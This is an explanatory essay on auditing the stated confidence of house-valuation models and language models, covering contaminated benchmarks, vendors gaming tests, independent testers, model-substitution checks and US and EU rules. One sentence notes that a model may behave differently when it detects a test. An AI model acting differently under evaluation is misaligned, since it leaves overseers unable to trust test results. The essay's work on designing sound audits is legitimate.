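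Ulch explains that a test against past sales is easy to cheat because a vendor can look up the recorded price and return something close to it. Testing before the sale becomes public isn't enough, because the listing price is already a strong clue to the sale price.

Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, measured how the Zestimate, the AVM of the property website Zillow, changes when a home is listed for sale. They checked about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks for two years. For Pittsburgh homes that went on sale, the average estimate was $223,000 just before listing and $249,000 just after, and the average listing price was $253,000. The estimate therefore moved about 85% of the way to the listing price. Some of the change may come from updated details about the house, but Zillow acknowledges using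 the listing price in its estimates.

In March 2022, Zillow reported a median error of 1.9% for listed homes and 6.9% for unlisted homes. If errors are normally distributed, over 99% of the estimates for listed homes would be within 10% of the sale price, but only 67% of those for unlisted homes would be. With fat-tailed Laplace errors, the shares would be 97% and 63%. A vendor with similar errors could therefore state 97% confidence that each estimate is within 10% and pass a calibration test on listed homes, while being overconfident by 30 points or more on the rest. HouseCanary's *Why Prelist Benchmarks Matter More for AVM Accuracy* says that 98% to 99% of homes are off the market at any given time.

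The AEI Housing Center, part of the American Enterprise Institute think tank, tested five vendors' AVMs on the same 10,000 randomly drawn properties in 34 counties, using valuations from 2018 to 2023, and kept the vendors' names confidential. Wierks describes the test in *First American–AVMs Take Center Stage as New Rules Spotlight Performance*. One of the five criteria was how far a valuation "springs" to the listing or sale price. Scores varied more on this than on any other criterion, and some vendors failed. Wierks works for First American, which benefits from attention to this problem because it sells an AVM and says a house's recent prices don't influence it.

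Using a listing price can be legitimate, since a lender financing a purchase knows the price too and may reasonably want an AVM that uses it. But the results of testing an AVM with listing prices don't apply to a refinancing, where the house usually isn't for sale.

For those loans, the tester should collect the estimate and its confidence before the house is listed. Since nobody knows which houses will be listed, vendors have to value a huge number of houses in advance. AVMetrics has planned monthly valuations of every US property for this purpose. The estimates will be months old by the time of sale, so changes in the market will count as errors unless the tester adjusts for them.

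Even this test can overstate the accuracy of an AVM whose estimates are public, because those estimates influence prices. Fu and colleagues estimate that raising the Zestimate by 1% before listing raises the listing price by about 0.7%. They also found that Zillow was more likely to remove an estimate that was far from the listing price, so a test that used only the remaining estimates would miss some of the likely errors.

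Ulch prefers to test against refinancing appraisals, because houses being refinanced usually have no listing price and most AVM vendors can't see the appraisals. But there are fewer of these appraisals when refinancing is slow, and an appraisal is an expert's opinion rather than a sale price.

### Contaminated and overused tests

Language models can learn reference outcomes without their vendors intending it. People copy public test questions and answers onto websites, and vendors later train models on text from those sites. Researchers call this contamination, and it can make stated confidence look much better than it is.

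Suppose a model has memorized 30 of a test's 100 answers. It gets all 30 right and states 100% confidence in them. It states 60% confidence in each of the other 70 and gets 60% of them right.

| | Contaminated test | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 60% |
| Average stated confidence | 72% | 60% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.168 | 0.240 |

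The model is calibrated in both cases, but it appears to tell right answers from wrong ones only because it recognizes questions it has seen. On new questions, its confidence is no more informative than a constant forecast.

Testers can prevent this with private questions or questions about future events. Private questions are expensive to write, and outsiders can't check them for errors, the way experts did with *Humanity's Last Exam*. They also become less private with use, because a vendor that runs its own model receives every question the tester sends. Questions about future events avoid these problems, but the tester has to wait for the outcomes, and such questions can't cover most everyday uses. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so test questions should resemble ordinary use as closely as possible.

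A vendor can also overfit to a public test by trying many versions of its system. Suppose it tests 20 versions of an AVM on the same 200 sales, and each version has a true hit rate of 79%. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the best would typically show a hit rate of about 84%. The vendor could publish only that version, state 84% confidence for every house and appear perfectly calibrated. Real versions share many errors, so the gain would be smaller, but the vendor could increase it by testing more versions.

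To prevent this, the tester can keep the final cases hidden and accept only one version from each vendor, named in advance. But outsiders can't check the results until the tester releases the cases, and the tester then needs new ones for the next test.

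## Independent testing and what laws and standards require

Hidden test cases and a version named in advance protect a test only if someone other than the vendor runs it. Most US lenders leave this testing to specialist firms, according to Wierks. Kennedy described the procedure of one such firm, AVMetrics, in the 2023 letter that proposed a Universal Confidence Score.

### From a recorded sale to a test result

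AVMetrics tests AVMs on 750,000 to 1.2 million properties a quarter. Kennedy describes these steps:

1. AVMetrics collects very recent sales between willing, unrelated parties and removes duplicates, bad addresses and other errors.
2. It sends every vendor the same list of properties at the same time, without the prices. It also sets the same inputs for every model, because many AVMs accept inputs that can change the value.
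3. Vendors run the list through their models and return the values, along with other outputs, within 48 hours.
4. AVMetrics checks that no model had access to the recent sale data, then compares the values with the prices.
5. It breaks the results down by market, price range and property type, and reports how the models compare.

Twice a year, vendors also answer about 100 questions on each model's data, methods, staffing and internal testing. The answers help lenders document how they chose a model, as regulators require.

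The shared list and inputs make the vendors' results comparable. The 48-hour deadline is a weaker safeguard, because software can look up a price in seconds. The test therefore depends on the sale still being missing from each vendor's data. Kennedy's letter describes the controls only as "multiple checks", and an outside reviewer would want to know what they are and how often models fail them. AVMetrics' planned monthly valuations of every US property would make these checks less important, because vendors would submit their values before the sales.

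The same data can test a vendor's stated confidence. In an earlier letter, Kennedy (2021) groups one model's valuations by their forecast standard deviation (FSD). In South Carolina, 1,125 usable valuations had an FSD of 7%. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, about 85% of those valuations should be within 10% of the sale price. Chance alone would seldom move that rate by more than two percentage points, so a rate of 80% would be strong evidence that the FSD was too small. A rate of 87% would not show that the FSD was too large, since fat-tailed errors with the same FSD would produce that rate.

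Kennedy uses the groups to choose a cutoff. Accepting only valuations with an FSD of 12% or less kept more than three quarters of them. About 88% of the accepted values were within 10%, just short of the 90% that Wierks calls the industry's baseline target, and 2.9% were more than 20% too high. The cutoff applies only to this model, because AVMetrics found that the same FSD can indicate very different performance from one AVM to another.

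A low confidence score doesn't always mean that a house is hard to value. Kennedy took the 129,000 valuations in which the best model in a 2020 study had the least confidence. The second-best model gave high-confidence values for 38,000 of the same properties, and those values tested well. A tester that examined only the first model's vendor would have classed those houses as hard to value.

### Certifying a model by its score

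In the 2023 letter, Kennedy proposed that third parties certify AVMs for particular uses. A certificate could cover a region, a price tier, a property type or a range of scores. For example, valuations with a score above 80 might qualify for one kind of loan, and those above 70 for a less risky one. Less accurate models could still be acceptable for marketing. A small lender could then buy a certified AVM instead of testing one itself. Kennedy estimates that rigorously testing an AVM for discrimination takes 100 to 400 hours a year.

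AVMetrics would be an obvious candidate to issue the certificates, and its clients already include lenders and almost all US AVM developers. The 2021 letter also recommended that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adopt a universal "Model Preference Table", which is AVMetrics' own trademarked ranking of AVMs. But the certification proposal would constrain AVMetrics too. It draws on the work of a task force that Kennedy chaired, which warned against relying on "a few independent testing firms that operate without standards".

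HouseCanary, an AVM vendor, has also proposed central certification for particular properties and transactions. Vendors gain from certificates because lenders can then use AVMs more widely. Neither testers nor vendors are neutral judges of how strict the certificate should be, though the proposal may still be sound.

If a certificate covers only scores above 80, a vendor has an incentive to change a 78 to an 81 so that the certificate covers more of its valuations. Testing the average above the cutoff may not reveal this. Suppose 900 certified valuations are within 10% of the price 95% of the time, while another 100 that scored just above 80 are that close only 65% of the time. The overall rate is still high, at 92%. The certifier therefore has to check the hit rate just above the cutoff separately.

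Certificates also become outdated as vendors change their models and markets shift. Kennedy suggested in 2021 that lenders state the date of their last AVM test on each appraisal waiver, and a test date would be useful on certificates too.

### Building the same audit for a language model

Language-model testers usually have to supply both the questions and the answers, whereas testers of property valuations can wait for the sale price. The questions also need to be new, with answers that are kept private or don't exist yet.

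When the answer key is private, customers have to trust that the tester won't change it after seeing the results. A cryptographic hash can guard against such a change. It is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing the file changes the fingerprint. The tester publishes the key's hash before the test, then publishes the questions and key after retiring them. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to confirm that the key is the original.

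The tester should also fix and publish the full elicitation protocol in advance. Vendors can tune their models to a published prompt, but customers can benefit from that tuning by using the same prompt. Customers would gain nothing from models tuned to published test questions.

Antivirus testing has a precedent for such a document. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test Plan 2026* (2026) describes a test under the rules of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, with sections on disputes and attestations, which are formal statements about how the test will run. In a language-model audit, most disputes would probably be about the answer key. The tester should decide them without knowing which vendor would benefit, and apply every correction to all vendors. Vendors could also attest that the version they submit is the one they sell.

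Each confidence level needs enough graded answers, but the tester doesn't have to grade every answer. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on 60% of questions, 90% on 30% and 70% on the remaining 10%, and the tester wants 300 graded answers at each level. The tester has to ask about 3,000 questions to get 300 answers at 70%, but can see the stated confidence before grading and so can grade a random 300 at each level, or 900 in all. To estimate accuracy over all 3,000 questions, the tester weights each level by how often the model used it. This works only if the answers at each level are picked at random, since grading the doubtful ones first would make the model look worse.

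The tester has to repeat the audit after each update. Reusing questions makes this cheaper, but they may have leaked to the vendor. Mixing old and new questions can reveal a leak. Suppose the tester randomly splits 1,000 questions in half, uses one half in the first audit and both halves in the second. If the updated model gets about 80% right, the scores on the two halves would seldom differ by more than five points by chance. A ten-point lead on the reused half would suggest that the vendor had learned those questions. Similar scores on both halves, higher than in the first audit, would suggest real improvement.

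### Live forecasting benchmarks

Questions about the future meet the requirement for unseen answers most simply. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions, none of which has a known answer when a forecaster submits its probabilities. As Epoch AI points out, no model can have seen the outcomes in training. The benchmark has two kinds of question:

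- Market questions come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and often concern one-off events.
- Dataset questions come from templates applied to regularly updated data, such as economic statistics and share prices.

The other two main live benchmarks, according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), are Prophet Arena and a series of tournaments run by Metaculus.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. An earlier update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. It projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

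By July 2026, several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a system from Cassi AI ranked first among the AI entries, and that it and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

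| Entry | p-value for a difference from superforecasters |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

A p-value of 0.14 means that chance would produce a gap at least this large 14% of the time if the two were equally accurate. That is too often to rule out equal accuracy, but it doesn't prove it. Cassi's result is closer to what we would expect from equally accurate forecasters.

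The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer AI systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures AI systems against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this argument, but the institute also acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The outdated human baseline matters less to a buyer comparing AI vendors, because their systems can answer the same current questions.

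The benchmark's headline score also takes some translation. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes the Brier Index, introduced in March 2026, on which 50% is equivalent to always stating 50% and 100% is perfect. A formula that fits both points is:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

At that time, superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI entrant scored 75.8. By this formula, their Brier scores would be about 0.039 and 0.059, so the ranking is the same under either measure.

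A more serious problem is that forecasters receive the current market price on market questions, so an entrant can get a good score just by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with the prices. Among those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of the 527 would appear to beat the price at the usual 5% level even if all were exactly as good as the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it.

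The forecasts can still be useful, since market prices are hard to beat. But a vendor's good score may reflect information in those prices, which its model won't have when a customer asks about something nobody is betting on. A tester could withhold the prices from the model or report how much the model's forecasts improve on them, if at all.

Results from Metaculus's tournaments were less favourable to AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that bots trailed professional forecasters in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, significantly in three. The professionals still led individual bots on Metaculus's newer leaderboard. The same analysis treats claims based on already settled questions as suspect, because information about the outcome can leak into the test.

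None of these benchmarks is yet an audit of the confidence that ordinary users see. ForecastBench's main tournament allows search tools, extra training and combinations of several models. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models, so its result doesn't show how well calibrated any one of those models is when a user asks it directly. *AIA Forecaster* also questions the relevance of some subjects, such as chess ratings and podcast rankings.

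ForecastBench publishes results after a modest delay. A system appears on the preliminary leaderboard once 225 of its dataset questions have settled, usually after about ten days, and on the main leaderboard 50 days after submission. A vendor could still replace its model within those 50 days, so the tester should publish the model version with the score.

### Is the tested model the one being sold?

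A vendor could submit its best model for an audit and serve customers a cheaper one. It could also change the model without meaning to deceive, for example by storing its weights at lower precision to save money. Researchers have proposed statistical and cryptographic ways to detect when the model being served differs from the one that was audited.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat it as a comparison of two samples. The tester puts the same prompts repeatedly to a trusted copy of the model and to the vendor's interface, then measures how similar the answers are:

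Difference = similarity within the first sample + similarity within the second − 2 × similarity between them

Suppose the trusted copy gives a confidence of 95 on 60% of runs and 90 on the rest, while the vendor's interface gives 95 on 90% of runs and 90 on the rest. If two answers count as similar only when they are identical, the similarities are 0.52 within the trusted sample, 0.82 within the vendor's and 0.58 between them. The difference is 0.52 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. For two identical models it would be zero, apart from chance. The tester shuffles the answers' source labels many times to see how large a difference chance could produce.

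The researchers' test had a median power of 77% to detect a range of changes to models, using an average of ten answers per prompt. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. A few hundred short requests cost little, so a customer could run such a test every week.

The test shows only that two sets of answers differ, not which model is better or whether either is calibrated. It also requires a trusted copy of the model, which the tester can run itself if the weights are public. With a closed model, the tester has to save answers during the audit and compare later ones with them. This can detect a change made after the audit, but not a vendor that served the tester a special model from the start.

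Substitution is much harder to detect when the vendor mixes models. If the vendor sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, the difference in the formula falls to one hundredth of its value under full substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on text have trouble detecting such random substitution and other subtle changes. Token probabilities gave stronger evidence, but many vendors don't provide them. The paper also discusses secure hardware that can certify which software and weights it is running. This works only if the vendor cooperates and the hardware's maker can be trusted.

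A cryptographic proof can connect the model to its confidence more directly. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, worried about an organisation that deliberately lowers a model's confidence for certain people and then refuses them service because the model is "uncertain". Their remedy works roughly as follows:

1. The vendor commits to its model's weights, which is like putting them in a sealed envelope that it can't later exchange.
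2. An auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes.
3. The vendor runs the committed model on them and groups the results by confidence.
4. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that the confidences came from that model and that the calibration error is within a set limit. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

The vendor can give customers similar proofs that the answers they received came from the committed model. Together, these proofs would rule out a model substitution that a statistical test might miss.

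However, the proof covers calibration only on the auditor's cases. If those cases include too few people from the group for which the vendor lowered the model's confidence, the model can still pass. If the vendor sees the cases before it commits to a model, it can train on them. The proof also can't correct errors in the answer key. Such proofs require far more computing than the predictions, and the experiments used models much smaller than today's leading language models. Repeated statistical tests are the practical choice for those larger models for now, while a proof could suit a small credit or valuation model.

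### What the rules require

The US rule for AVMs comes closest to regulating stated confidence. Six agencies issued *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), which took effect on 1 October 2025. It applies to lenders and issuers of mortgage-backed securities when they use an AVM to value a borrower's main home for a lending decision or certain securitization decisions. They must have policies and controls designed to:

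- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
- guard against manipulated data
- try to prevent conflicts of interest
- make sure that random samples are tested and reviewed
- comply with nondiscrimination laws

In June 2026, eCFR's *Quality control standards*, from the government's continuously updated online version of federal regulations, still listed the same five standards.

In the rule, "high level of confidence" refers to how far a lender can trust an AVM's estimates, and a vendor's printed 95% doesn't establish that. The rule sets no minimum score and doesn't require an AVM to print one. A lender could reasonably use a calibrated score as evidence of compliance, but it could also rely on other tests of accuracy.

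Some commenters had asked for standardized confidence scores and minimum testing standards. The agencies declined, arguing that uniformity could interfere with appropriate uses of AVMs and that detailed rules would soon be out of date. Their objection is reasonable for rules about methods, since a rule written for one kind of model might not suit the next. But having all scores refer to the same event wouldn't restrict how vendors build their models.

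Others wanted an independent nonprofit organisation to test AVMs for accuracy and racial bias. The agencies replied that outside testers and standard-setters could be useful, and left lenders free to hire them. A lender shouldn't rely solely on a vendor's claims about its own testing, but it doesn't have to run its own tests if it has suitable procedures for judging whether the vendor's testing is adequate.

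Vendors have responded by promoting their tests. Cotality, for instance, says that its blind tests withhold sales activity on the house from the AVM, and that its testing and monitoring exceed the rule's requirements. A lender would still need to see the results and know how Cotality chose the houses.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life, and providers must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where applicable, to help users interpret the output, so a confidence percentage would arguably need an explanation. But a provider can declare that its system is right 90% of the time without showing that its individual confidences are calibrated, and the Act sets no common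 scale for them.

Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually fill this gap. For now, the providers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses assess their own compliance, while some systems, such as certain biometric ones, must be assessed by an outside body. The list includes judging people's creditworthiness but doesn't name house valuation. Providers of general-purpose language models have separate duties, which don't include publishing calibration results.

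The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

Technical standards could supply the missing detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to support the Act, including one on accuracy. Once the Commission recognises such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. If the accuracy standard specified how to test stated confidence, many vendors would have a strong reason to run those tests.

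The existing international standards are voluntary. ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) covers methods for measuring how well machine-learning systems classify cases. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. An outside auditor can certify compliance with it, but the certificate doesn't cover the calibration of the organisation's model. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to measure performance under conditions like those of actual use, and to involve independent assessors or internal experts who didn't build the system.

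| Document | Must vendors show calibration? | Is there a common scale? | Is outside testing compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AVM rule | No | No | No, but lenders must have random samples tested |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | No, but they must declare accuracy | No | Only for some high-risk systems |
| NIST framework | No | No | No, the framework is voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No | Only for a certificate of good management |
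| Common Confidence Score | The definition implies it, but MISMO has announced no pass mark | Yes | MISMO has announced no such requirement |

MISMO says its score supports compliance with the US AVM rule. The two fit together because the score defines a number that lenders can test and the rule requires them to arrange some testing, but neither requires anyone to publish the result.

Investors and rating agencies can also demand calibration results without waiting for a regulator. Kennedy reports that in 2020 the rating agency Moody's lowered its assessment of a JPMorgan Chase business that bought mortgages for resale, largely because of how the business chose among automated valuation models and the lack of data on how well that method worked.

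### Who should test, and who should pay

**A firm paid by vendors** can start quickly and get their cooperation. A new organisation would struggle to match AVMetrics' regular access to most commercial AVMs. Frequent testing also helps vendors find mistakes, which gives them a reason to pay even when the results are bad.

The danger is that the firm depends on the companies it judges. *TestMyAV*, a blog post from the antivirus-testing company MRG Effitas, warns that a vendor that sponsors a test can withhold the results if it loses, and can schedule the test for just after it has improved its product. Suppose four equally good vendors compete and one of them sponsors five independent tests. The sponsor has a 76% chance of winning at least one, and could advertise only its wins. Publishing every result, including those of vendors that withdraw after seeing their scores, would prevent this.

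Vendors can also influence a test by helping to design it. In 2025, Veros argued that some current AVM testing methods are biased and misrepresent accuracy in real lending. Veros may be right, and vendors often understand the technical problems best. But a vendor that changes the test can also change its own ranking, so others should review its proposals. The same caution applies to MISMO's working group on AVM standards, which MISMO's *Automated Valuation Model (AVM) DWG* describes as "powered by Zillow Home Loans", a sister business of a major AVM producer.

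A public body doesn't need to please vendors and could require all of them to take part. Public organisations have run common tests of weather forecasts for decades. A public tester could also publish named results. The AEI Housing Center tested five automated valuation models but didn't name them, so its results couldn't help a lender choose among them.

But a public body may lack the staff to keep up with new models, and a vendor might challenge a bad result in court. Once a government's test decides who may sell a product, vendors have more reason to build their systems around the test. The US agencies' refusal to set detailed standards suggests that a compulsory federal test of AVMs is unlikely soon. A public body could more easily begin by publishing test cases and results without a pass mark.

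**A consortium of buyers** would be made up of the companies that lose money when confidence is wrong. Lenders also hold appraisals and loan records that a tester needs. If 20 lenders each spent Kennedy's 100 to 400 hours a year on their own tests, they would spend 2,000 to 8,000 hours in total, much of it on the same models. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Lenders and Developers Both Seeking AVM Test Standards* describes an earlier attempt of about this size, the Collateral Risk Consortium. However, FNC, a supplier to the industry, set up even this buyers' group.

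AVM buyers don't always want accurate values. A lender that plans to sell a loan may prefer a high value and a high score, which make the loan easier to approve and sell. Similarly, Kennedy warned that because Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's AVMs differ, lenders could submit a loan to whichever one had overvalued the house. Investors and mortgage insurers, who bear the later losses, should therefore have a say in the consortium. The consortium would also have to decide whether to share its results with lenders that hadn't paid. Keeping the results secret would protect the members' investment but leave small lenders without help.

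For house valuations, the best arrangement seems to be a buyers' consortium that includes investors and hires an experienced testing firm. The buyers would choose the cases and own the results, and the firm would do the technical work. Vendors could pay a fixed fee regardless of their scores, with no right to stop publication.

Buyers of language models have less in common. A law firm and a hospital need different questions, and neither can rely on a market to supply the answers. Separate consortia could write and grade questions for their own fields, while a public body maintained the shared protocol and checked that vendors hadn't substituted another model. Grading would remain the main expense. If a consortium of 20 law firms needed 900 graded answers, each firm could grade 45, which would take about 11 hours at 15 minutes an answer.
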